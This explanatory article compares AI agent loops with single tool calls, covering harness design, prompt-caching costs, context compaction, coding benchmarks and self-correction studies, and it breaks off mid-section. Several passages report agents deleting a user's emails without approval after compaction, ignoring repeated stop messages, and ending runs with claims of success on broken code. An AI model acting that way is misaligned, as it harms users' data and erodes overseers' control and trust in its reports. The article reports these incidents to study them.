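# Agent loops and single tool calls: what repeated tool use adds, and whether it can drive self-improvement

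## What is the difference between one tool call and an agent loop?

Software engineers now commonly use "AI agent" to mean a program that lets a language model use tools repeatedly until it finishes a task. A tool might be a web search, a terminal command or a physics simulation, and the model sees each result before choosing its next step. In a simpler design, the model uses a tool once and then has to answer. When both designs use the same model and tools, any difference in their results comes from what happens after the first tool result arrives. Repeated tool use also matters for self-improvement, because a system that keeps testing its own work leaves a record of what succeeded and what failed, which developers can use to improve the system.

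### Language models, tools and the context window

A language model is a neural network that continues text. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly complete with "mat". Larger models trained on more text can complete a Python function, or a transcript that ends just before an assistant answers a user's question, which is how chat products work. The model reads and writes tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or parts of words. Its output depends on the input and on its weights, the numbers inside the network that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the surrounding software has to resend the whole transcript with every new message.

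A model can produce only text, as Weber points out in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (2026). A tool call gets around this limit. It is output in a set format that names a tool and supplies its arguments, the values the tool needs to run. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the model writes a request for a tool named get_weather, with the location set to Paris. The developer's program looks up the weather and gets a temperature of 25 degrees. It then sends the model the original question, the request and the result, and the model writes an ordinary sentence giving the temperature.

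The harness is the program that runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. It also builds the model's input and enforces limits on the calls. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a language model plus a harness. The model can only request a tool call. If the harness refuses the request, it returns the refusal as text in place of the result, and the model continues from there.

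Even one tool call therefore takes two passes through the model, one to write the request and another to turn the result into an answer. A model may also write several requests in one pass, such as one for the weather in Paris and one for the weather in Bogotá. This still counts as the single-call case, because the model chose every request before any result came back.

All of this text has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The window covers output as well as input, as Bolin (2026) notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent. Instructions, tool descriptions, earlier messages and tool results all take up room in it. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, have a window of one million tokens, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's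 performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. An agent can fill even this window, because it may make hundreds of tool calls on one request and each result stays in the transcript. As the number of tokens grows, accuracy and recall fall, an effect Anthropic calls context rot.

### One failing test, three designs

Software tests are short programs that run a piece of code and report whether it behaved as intended. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of its agent software documentation, follows an agent through the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a code file. The same request shows what the simpler designs lack.

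A model without tools has only that sentence to go on. It cannot open the file or run the tests, but it can list common causes or ask for more information. If the user pastes in the code and the error message, the model may well write a good fix, but the user then has to edit the file, run the tests and report the results, which the harness does in an agent loop.

Suppose the model now gets a single call. It could run the tests and learn that three of them fail, but it would then have to answer without having read the code. It could edit the code instead, but without having seen what was already there. With a single batch of calls, the model could run the tests and read the files together and base its correction on both, but it couldn't check whether the correction works. One batch isn't enough for the whole job because the model needs to read the file before it can make a sensible edit,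 and it can only test the edit afterwards.

In Anthropic's example, the agent starts by running the tests, and the harness returns three failures. The agent next reads auth.ts and the test file. It then edits auth.ts and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The model then replies that it has fixed the bug. Because this reply contains no tool call, the harness ends the loop. If a test had still failed, the harness would have added the new error message to the transcript, and the model could have tried again. A developer can also cap the number of rounds. A cap of two would have stopped this run after the agent read the files and before it edited auth.ts.

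The example is an illustration for programmers and doesn't measure how often agents succeed. It does show that, without a cap, the model decides when to stop. The run ends when the model replies without a tool call, whether or not the tests have passed. A model that stops too early will report success on broken code unless the harness or a person checks.

Such runs vary widely in length. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and found that the median stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop took about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, stretches grew from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Many tasks need no loop. One lookup answers the Paris weather question, and further calls would only add cost and delay.

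### What counts as an agent

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, gives the definition of a large language model (LLM) agent that fits this design most closely: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The definition includes a goal because a goal implies a condition for stopping the loop. Willison deliberately did not require that a user set the goal, since some agents set goals for other agents. He also did not list memory as a separate requirement, because the transcript of earlier steps already serves as short-term memory.

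Willison had avoided the word "agent" for years. He once collected 211 definitions of it from Twitter users and had a language model sort them, which produced 13 groups. The question of what an agent is also predates language models. He cites a 1994 paper by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, which reports that researchers already found the question embarrassing.

There is still no agreed definition of "agent". Weber reviews the competing definitions and finds that some require tools, others planning, and others a degree of control over the course of execution. Weber counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response as an agent, with or without tools. Anthropic's study of autonomy counted any AI system with tools that let it act, which suited a study that could mostly examine customers' tool calls only one at a time. OpenAI's press material for an October 2025 event,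 quoted by Willison (2025), described an agent as a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user. The model with no tools in the example above is an agent under Weber's definition, and the weather lookup is one under Anthropic's. Figures on the use or safety of "agents" are therefore hard to compare without knowing which definition was used for each. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted (2025)* warns that such disagreements spread beyond research and can affect public perceptions and even policy. Willison's definition is the most useful for working out what repetition adds, because it includes the loop and excludes the single call.

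Agents are harder to distinguish from workflows. In a workflow, the developer sets the steps in advance and the language model fills in some of them. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes the two by what directs the process, which is the developer's prewritten code in a workflow and the model in an agent. A workflow for the failing test might run the tests, send the errors and auth.ts to the model, save the corrected file, run the tests again and email the result to a programmer. This would work as long as the bug was in auth.ts. If it was in another file, the workflow would have no step for opening that file, whereas an agent could follow the error message there.

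A developer could also write a workflow that repeats, sending each new error back to the model until the tests pass. This comes close to Willison's wording, because it is a loop with tools and a goal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents from workflows by the cycle of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome, but a repeating workflow goes through much the same cycle. Whether the model or the developer's code controls the process seems a better test. Weber notes that some authors reserve the word "autonomous" for systems in which a language model determines how many model calls a task takes. The developer's code determines this in the repeating workflow, by checking the tests, while in an agent the model chooses each step and decides when to stop, a pattern that researchers call ReAct, short for "reason and act".

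Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that benefit from predictability, and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. It also warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. It thinks a single well-prepared model call is enough for many applications.

### Learning within a run and learning by training

The agent in the example did better on its second look at the tests than it could have at the start. In an everyday sense it had learned something, but its weights had not changed. The harness had added the error messages and file contents to the transcript, so the same network had more information to work from and produced a better continuation. Researchers call this in-context learning. The benefit is lost when a new run begins with an empty transcript.

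Some of what an agent learns during a run can be kept outside the model. Anthropic describes how an agent may save notes to a file, which the harness then places at the start of the next session. Developers can also rewrite the agent's instructions or give it better tools. Willison writes in *What is agentic engineering?* that language models do not learn from their past mistakes, but coding agents can if people deliberately update the instructions and the harness. These changes last from run to run, but they act only through the text the model receives and the tools available to it.

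Training changes the model's weights, so it can change the model's behaviour in every later run, with or without notes. The kind of training most relevant to agents is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A verifier is whatever produces the reward, whether a program or another model. For code, a set of tests is the obvious choice. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, with the model's reasoning, actions and tool results in order.

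*AgentGym-RL* (2025), which presents a method for training agents on long tasks, describes the loop formally. The model's policy π gives the probability of each possible action in a given situation and depends on the weights θ. The model acts, receives an observation, and acts again. After N rounds, the environment assigns the whole trajectory τ a reward r(τ) between 0 and 1. For the failing test, r(τ) might be 1 if all three tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise. Learning during a run means accumulating observations while θ stays constant, whereas training changes θ to raise the model's expected reward.

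Training also differs between one step and many. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compares two forms of reinforcement learning for language models. In the older form, an episode consists of one prompt and one response with a single score. In the form suited to agents, an episode runs over many steps, each action can change the situation the model faces next, and the model observes only part of that situation. For example, an agent that never opens a faulty file has no information about it. The reward may arrive only when the task is over, or developers may add smaller rewards along the way. A reward that arrives only at the end covers every action in the episode, including any that contributed nothing, so the training algorithm needs many episodes to tell the useful actions from the wasted ones.

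Developers already train models on the records of agent runs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the company optimised Claude on records of thousands of successful runs that used its standard tools for running commands and editing files. The company says that, as a result, Claude calls these tools more reliably and recovers from errors more gracefully than it does with a custom tool that does the same job.

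## How does an agent loop run, step by step?

The pseudocode below, which is code written for people to read, shows a complete agent loop. The transcript is the text that the model receives at each call.

```
transcript = instructions + tool definitions + user's request
repeat:
    output = model(transcript)
    add output to transcript
    if output contains no tool call:
        stop and show output to the user
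    for each tool call in output:
        if the permissions allow the call:
            result = run the tool
        else:
            result = "refused"
        add result to transcript
    if transcript is close to the context limit:
        transcript = shorter version of transcript
    if the run has used up its steps, time or money:
        stop
```

The language model does its work in the third line. The harness, which is ordinary software, carries out all the others.

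### One request through OpenAI's Codex

Bolin traces the request "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md" through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. README.md is the file that introduces a software project. A good deal of other text comes before this request in the model's input. OpenAI's server supplies a system message, and the harness supplies tool definitions and general instructions written for the particular model. Each definition gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments. Codex has tools for running shell commands, keeping a list of planned steps and searching the web, and users can connect others, such as a weather service.

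The harness then adds messages about this run. One describes which folders the agent may write to, whether it may use the network, and when it must ask the user before running a command. Others contain any standing instructions from the user and the name of the current folder. The user's request comes last. Each message has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant.

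The model's first output contains some reasoning and a call to the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the reasoning, the call and the text of the file to the transcript, and sends everything back to the model. The model can now use the file's contents to choose its next call. This cycle repeats until the model produces its final message, "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture." The harness then returns control to the user. The main product is the edited file on the user's disk, which the message only reports. In Bolin's example, the user replies that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and the harness appends this reply to the same transcript and starts the loop again.

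### The origin of the pattern in ReAct

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) established the cycle of reasoning, action and result. Earlier work had mostly studied written reasoning and the choice of actions separately. *ReAct* enlarged the agent's set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all pieces of text. An action from A affects the environment and returns an observation. A piece of text from L, called a thought, affects nothing outside the model, but it joins the context and so influences later choices. Without additional training, Google's PaLM-540B followed the format thought, action, observation after receiving a few worked examples.

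ReAct's main test was ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does household chores, such as finding a sheet of paper and examining it under a desk lamp. With the best of six prompts, ReAct completed 71% of 134 games. The same loop without thoughts completed 45%, and a system trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task completed 37%. Without thoughts, the model lost track of the game's state and, in one case, kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, thoughts raised the share of fully correct purchases from 30.1% to 40.0%.

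The model acted in a loop both with and without thoughts, so these gains come from the written reasoning and not from repetition. Yao and colleagues' question-answering tests come closer to comparing a tool-using loop with reasoning alone, and the results were mixed. On HotpotQA, which requires facts from several articles, ReAct with a simple Wikipedia search answered 27.4% of questions correctly, against 29.4% for reasoning without tools. On a fact-checking test, ReAct scored higher, at 60.9% against 56.3%. Unhelpful search results accounted for 23% of the HotpotQA failures the researchers examined, and the model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

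*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) challenged even the ALFWorld result. It attributed the performance to how closely the worked examples resembled the test tasks, and found that trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could affect performance. The objection weakens the original evidence but applies less to current agents, because developers now train models to use tools instead of relying on a few examples in the prompt.

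### Why long runs cost more

The model rereads the whole transcript at every call. If the first prompt has P tokens and each step adds a tokens, then n model calls read

nP + a × n(n − 1)/2

tokens in all. Take a prompt of 5,000 tokens and steps of 1,000. The first call reads 5,000 tokens, the second 6,000 and the fiftieth 54,000. The total for 50 calls is 250,000 + 1,225,000 = 1,475,000 tokens, although the transcript is only 54,000 tokens long at the last call. Doubling the run to 100 calls raises the total to 5,450,000, because the second term grows with the square of n.

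Prompt caching removes most of this expense. As a model processes text, it computes intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later tokens. OpenAI's guide to caching explains that its servers can save these results and reuse them when the next request begins with exactly the same text. An agent's requests begin the same way as long as the harness only adds to the end of the transcript. On its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store tokens and a tenth or a twentieth of that price to reuse them. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists prices for Claude Fable 5.2 of $8 per million ordinary input tokens, $10 for tokens stored in the cache and $0.20 for tokens reused. At those prices, the example has the following input costs, not counting output.

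| Model calls | Tokens read in all | New tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a single tool call) | 11,000 | 6,000 | $0.09 | $0.06 |
| 50 | 1,475,000 | 54,000 | $11.80 | $0.82 |
| 500 | 127,250,000 | 504,000 | $1,018 | $30.39 |

Bolin writes that with cache hits, the computation needed to run the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than to its square. The customer still pays for rereading old text, at a steep discount, and that part of the bill grows with the square of the length. It accounts for about a third of the bill at 50 calls and over four fifths at 500.

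If something near the start of the transcript changes, the cache can't be used for anything after it. Codex once had a bug that listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses. To avoid such misses when the user moves to another folder during a session, the harness appends a new message instead of editing the old one. Caches also expire. Anthropic's lasts five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used it. If a simulation runs for ten minutes, the developer has to pay to store the whole history again on the next call. The developer can have it stored for an hour instead, at twice the normal input price.

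### Compaction and what it loses

Caching reduces the computation needed to process a long transcript but doesn't shorten it, so the transcript still has to fit in the context window. Compaction replaces the transcript with a shorter version. Usually the harness has the model summarise the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary. Because this rewrites the start of the transcript, it can also reset the cache. Codex users once had to type a command to start compaction, but the harness now does it automatically when the transcript passes a set length. OpenAI offers the same service to other developers.

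In February 2026, Summer Yue asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. The inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote in a post that Willison quotes. The agent began clearing the inbox and kept going despite several messages telling it to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident as an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*, using an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, when given only a prompt such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction.

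Standard test scores can miss this kind of loss. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on long tasks from benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores hardly changed whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. The score of an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on one benchmark with the earlier compaction. In another benchmark, the agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, even though the harness included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Salle and colleagues argue that scores hold up because agents can recover their progress by rereading their own files, while rules get lost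 because they exist only in the transcript.

They found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6% of the users' requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Overall, the summaries kept 81% of the users' constraints. Wang and colleagues report that only 17% survived in their tests, but they used mostly smaller open-weight models and usually stated each constraint once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material. The real sessions are probably the better guide to everyday coding.

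Wang and colleagues also tried keeping the user's constraints in a separate list and adding it back after each compaction, which preserved over 90% of the constraints. However, keeping a constraint doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. When they restated the instruction in the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions.

### What the harness controls

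A permission check in the harness works whether or not the model still has the instruction in its context. If the harness in Yue's case had required approval for every deletion, the agent could have requested deletions but not deleted anything without approval. The harness that Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* rejects any file path outside the project, blocks edits to files the agent hasn't read, and sorts each action into allow, ask or deny. But the restrictions in Codex cover only its own shell tool, so tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own.

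The harness also sets the budget, which may limit the number of model calls, the running time or the length of each response. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 minutes for each programming task and graded whatever code existed at the deadline. The limit cut off 78 of the 642 runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 65 of those 78 still passed. A limit on the main agent's calls may not count calls made by its helpers.

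Even the decision to stop isn't always the model's. Agents tended to quit early in one of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, so the harness answered any message without a tool call by telling the agent to continue. Fan and colleagues' harness addresses the opposite problem by inserting a reminder into the transcript when the agent keeps making the same call with the same arguments.

### Variants of the loop

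Several common variations on the loop reduce the number of model calls or the text each call adds to the transcript. When a model requests several tools at once, the harness can run them in parallel if none changes anything the others read. The model can also write a short program that calls several tools and returns only the final result, which keeps the intermediate output out of the transcript. Fan and colleagues found that models skilled with shell commands worked well with the shell as their only general tool, and at much lower cost, partly because they combined several operations in one call. Weaker models did better with separate tools for reading, searching and editing.

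An agent can also hand part of a task to a sub-agent, a second loop with its own transcript, and receive only the result. This keeps the main transcript short and may avoid compaction, though the sub-agent's model calls still cost money.

### How much does the harness matter?

Harnesses vary widely in complexity. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of coding agents and found that one offered the model no tools and another offered 35. The choice of harness seems to have affected scores more for an older model than for later ones. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and found that they ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness. The highest score came from Agentless, which runs a fixed sequence of steps with no agent loop. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, scores ranged only from 73.2% to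 77.6%, and a minimal harness came within one percentage point of the highest.

Scores from single runs can be misleading, because the same agent often solves different tasks when it tries again. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared the effect of switching harnesses with that of a plain rerun. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model one shell tool and never compacts the transcript. On 45 hard programming tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did switching harnesses. Switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 percentage points, averaged over four models.

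Dan and colleagues found a similar result with three models in three harnesses. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Success rates were mostly above 90%, which left little room for a better harness to help, but Liu and Han also found no harness that was consistently best on much harder tasks. Simple loops seem to do about as well as elaborate ones on current coding benchmarks.

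Harnesses differ far more in token use and cost than in success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a 40-fold gap between harnesses in tokens per solved task, while success rates differed by at most 8 points. Liu and Han measured cost differences of up to three or four times for the same model. The formula for the length of a run helps explain these differences. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every call, against 800 for mini-SWE-agent, so its P is much larger. With one DeepSeek model, though, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and used the most tokens of the three harnesses. New features can also increase token use without improving results. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of one harness on a fixed model, and by Liu and Han's summary, token use nearly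 doubled with no significant gain in score.

The harness does affect success when it prevents mechanical failures. In Lewis (2026), *Same Model, Different Harness*, a model limited to a window of about 20,000 tokens solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43, when the harness shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work. Fan and colleagues likewise found that managing the context helped most in small windows, mainly by preventing overflow. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other harnesses with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. An agent that rewrites its own harness may therefore gain more from fixing faults specific to its model than from adding general features.

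## What does repeated feedback add to a single call?

In an agent loop, later questions can depend on earlier answers, as in the example of the failing tests. The size of this advantage varies by task, but we can calculate it exactly for one common programming problem.

### Finding one bad change among 1,024

Suppose a program worked last month but crashes today. Its programmers have made 1,024 successive changes since then, and exactly one introduced the bug. They kept every version, and testing a version shows whether the bug was already there.

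To find which of 1,024 changes introduced a bug, an agent can first test the version after change 512. If that version crashes, one of the first 512 changes caused the bug, and if it works, one of the last 512 did. The agent then tests the midpoint of the remaining half. Each test halves the number of possible changes, so ten tests leave only one, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Suppose someone has to choose every test before seeing any result. To tell whether change 300 or change 301 is to blame, they need to test the version that includes change 300 but not 301, because every other version gives the same result whichever of the two is at fault. The same is true of each of the 1,023 neighbouring pairs, so it takes 1,023 tests to be certain. Ten evenly spaced tests would still leave about 93 changes that could be to blame.

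A search can also use a design in between, running k tests in each of r rounds to pick out one change from (k + 1)ʳ.

| Rounds | Tests in each round | Tests in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Most of the reduction in tests comes from adding the second round. If each test takes ten minutes and the programmers have 31 computers, two rounds take 20 minutes and ten rounds take 100, so the ten-round design uses the fewest tests but isn't the fastest.

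The advantage of adaptive choice also depends on which tests are possible. If the programmers could switch each change on or off separately, ten tests chosen in advance would be enough, and adaptive choice would save no tests. They would number the changes from 0 to 1,023 in binary and, in the first test, switch on only the changes whose first digit is 1. The second test would do the same for the second digit, and so on. The pattern of crashes would then give the number of the faulty change. Real changes usually build on earlier ones, which rules this method out.

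### Separating feedback from extra effort

An agent may outperform a single call for reasons other than adaptive choice. It usually receives more information that the model could not work out by reasoning, such as the contents of files. It also does more computation, because it writes more text and makes more attempts. And it can undo mistakes, such as an edit that broke the tests, whereas a model with a single call cannot change its first edit.

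An agent loop uses more computation than a single call, so the fair control is best-of-N sampling, in which the model makes N independent attempts, a verifier scores them, and the best one becomes the answer. For the failing tests in auth.ts, the model could write ten corrections separately, and the harness could run the tests on each. An agent could also test ten corrections, but it would read the errors from each one before writing the next. If the agent succeeds more often with the same amount of computation, then reading the errors helped beyond the benefit of having ten tries.

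Ten tries can achieve a lot on their own. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.2 and N = 10, the chance that at least one independent attempt succeeds is 89%. An agent that raised its success rate from 20% to 80% over ten rounds would still do worse than ten separate attempts. But if p is close to zero, perhaps because the correction depends on a file the model hasn't seen, further attempts add almost nothing until the model sees it.

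A fair comparison uses the same verifier and the same budget for both methods. Counting attempts may not be enough, because an agent rereads its transcript at every step, so ten rounds can use more compute than ten separate attempts. If each test is a slow simulation, the number of simulations may be the better measure. A stricter control keeps the loop but shuffles the results the model receives, so the model reads just as much text but can't learn which choice led to which result.

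Researchers without a verifier can take a majority vote among the independent answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used this control to re-examine debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% after two rounds of debate, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But the debate used nine responses per problem, and a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Debate had looked useful only because it was originally compared with a vote among fewer responses.

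### The early evidence from software engineering

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) compared an agent with a one-pass design on SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from real Python projects. In each task, a model has to resolve a reported issue and pass tests it can't see. In the one-pass design, a search program fetched the files that best matched the issue, and the model wrote a fix without running anything. The agent could search, edit and run code. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the tasks in one pass and 12.47% as an agent. Claude 3 Opus improved from 3.79% to 10.46%.

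The agent also cost about 12 times as much with GPT-4 Turbo, and the study didn't test 12 one-pass attempts. As a rough estimate from the best-of-N formula, at least one of 12 attempts would succeed on about 15% of tasks if every task had the same 1.31% chance of success at each attempt. The true figure would almost certainly be lower, because some tasks are much harder than others and a search that misses the faulty file will miss it every time. Someone would also have to pick the correct attempt without seeing the benchmark's tests. The study therefore shows that an agent beat one pass by a wide margin, but not how much of the margin came from feedback.

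A second comparison separates the effect of the loop from the effect of better tools. On a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% in one pass, 11.00% in a loop with ordinary shell commands, and 18.00% in a loop with SWE-agent's purpose-built commands. Just over half of the total gain came with the ordinary shell loop. One of SWE-agent's commands rejected edits that contained certain errors and prompted the agent to try again, which made mistakes easier to undo.

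More steps didn't always help. When Yang and colleagues gave the agent a search tool that showed matches one at a time, it tended to look through every match and could use up its budget. It solved 12.0% of the tasks with this tool and 15.7% with no special search tool.

Scores have since risen so far that these benchmarks have lost much of their use. R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had checked. By then OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently, which found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Leading models had also seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 could reproduce one fix exactly from a short piece of the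 task description. A model that remembers a fix doesn't need feedback, so an agent may do no better than a single call on such a task.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 69.9% and GPT-6 Astra 65.5% on a newer benchmark, FrontierSWE v2. These figures show how much coding agents have improved since 2024, but without one-pass scores for the same models, they don't show how much the loop contributes.

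### Self-correction without outside feedback

A model can also loop without tools, by reviewing its own answer and trying again. This adds computation and a chance to undo mistakes, but no new outside information. Huang and colleagues tested this by having models answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again, for up to two rounds. In a second version, the researchers used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model tried again only if its last answer was wrong.

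| Test and model | First answer | After two rounds of self-review | Stopping once correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths, GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| Grade-school maths, GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| Common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| Common-sense questions, GPT-4 | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Self-review lowered every score in the table. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer, but it more often changed a correct answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

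The last column overstates how well the models correct themselves. The researchers stopped the loop at the first correct answer, so another attempt could turn a wrong answer into a right one but never the reverse. The common-sense questions are multiple choice, so even random guessing would have raised the score. Still, the column shows how much a reliable signal of success helps. A test suite can provide that signal for code, as long as the tests are sound.

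These were models from 2023 and earlier, and developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested such models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Combining independent answers worked better than having the model answer repeatedly in sequence, especially for two of the model families. Within the sequential method, simply telling the model to answer again worked better than asking it to find problems in its previous answer.

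Some evidence does show a benefit from repeated revision. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, ran four models through 12 turns of revision on 50 problems each in code, mathematics and scientific ideas. On difficult maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 6.9% to 40.5%. Most of the new correct answers came in the last five turns. Asking the models to explain each step in more detail worked far better than asking for a different method.

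The code got worse over repeated turns. With a prompt that asked for faster code, Claude's solutions passed the tests 90% of the time at the first turn. The stronger models' pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. With vague instructions to improve the code, Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length.

The experiment's design probably explains part of this decline. From the second turn on, the model received only its previous output and an instruction to improve it, without the original task or any test results, so it could easily have removed something the tests required. An ordinary coding agent keeps the task in its transcript and can run tests, so it should do much better. The maths gains also need a control, since Javaji and colleagues didn't compare 12 turns with 12 independent attempts. Longer explanations may have helped simply by giving the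 model more room to reason.

Together, these studies suggest that repeating a loop cannot reliably replace checking the work against something outside the model. Extra reasoning can help, but independent attempts often use the same computation better. An agent that writes code will therefore probably gain more from running a test than from reviewing its own work again.

### When outside feedback doesn't help

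Even accurate results are useful only if the model can interpret them. The model's weights stay fixed during a run, so feedback can change the model's input but not how the model interprets it. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) starts from this point. In its experiments, models wrote kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. In each of up to five rounds, one model call gave advice based on the results and another rewrote the code.

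In CUDA, a widely used language for Nvidia's chips, the share of kernels that compiled and gave correct results generally rose from round to round. In TVM IR, a much rarer language, the share fell each round. Redko and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of each language the models had seen in training. But the tasks also differed. In CUDA the models had to translate a program from another language, while in TVM IR they had to speed up a program that was already correct, so their changes could break working code. Familiarity with the language is still a plausible cause, since a model that barely knows a language is likely to introduce new errors while correcting old ones.

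Models can also choose the next test poorly. In another experiment by the same group, models saw the results of ten random trials on a simple mathematical function and then proposed five more. Each proposal was close to the best trial so far. This works if the best solution is nearby, but otherwise the model could miss it. In the bug search, this would be like repeatedly testing versions next to the last one instead of halving the range.

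Developers also have to decide how many results the model should see before it makes a change. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, had a model improve programs that play Atari games. The model revised the program either after a single move and its immediate reward or after a longer stretch of play. Longer stretches worked better in four of the eight games, including Space Invaders, where a shot pays off only later, and single moves worked better in the rest.

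The same researchers tuned a prompt for reasoning problems by showing the model one, three or five worked examples before each revision. With larger batches, results often improved faster at first but could then level off. Smaller batches gave more erratic results that sometimes kept improving. The best batch size differed between tasks. Waiting for more evidence makes each revision better informed but leaves fewer chances to revise, as with the choice between 2 and 10 rounds of bug tests.

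### When a single call is enough

*A Single Rewrite Suffices* (Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case against many rounds of feedback. It studies a Microsoft chat assistant that sends each request to one of nine skills, such as email or calendar, by comparing the request with a written description of each skill. If two descriptions are too similar, requests go to the wrong skill. The researchers had a language model rewrite the descriptions after seeing which requests had gone to the wrong skill. They measured the results by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a skill receives requests meant for another or misses its own.

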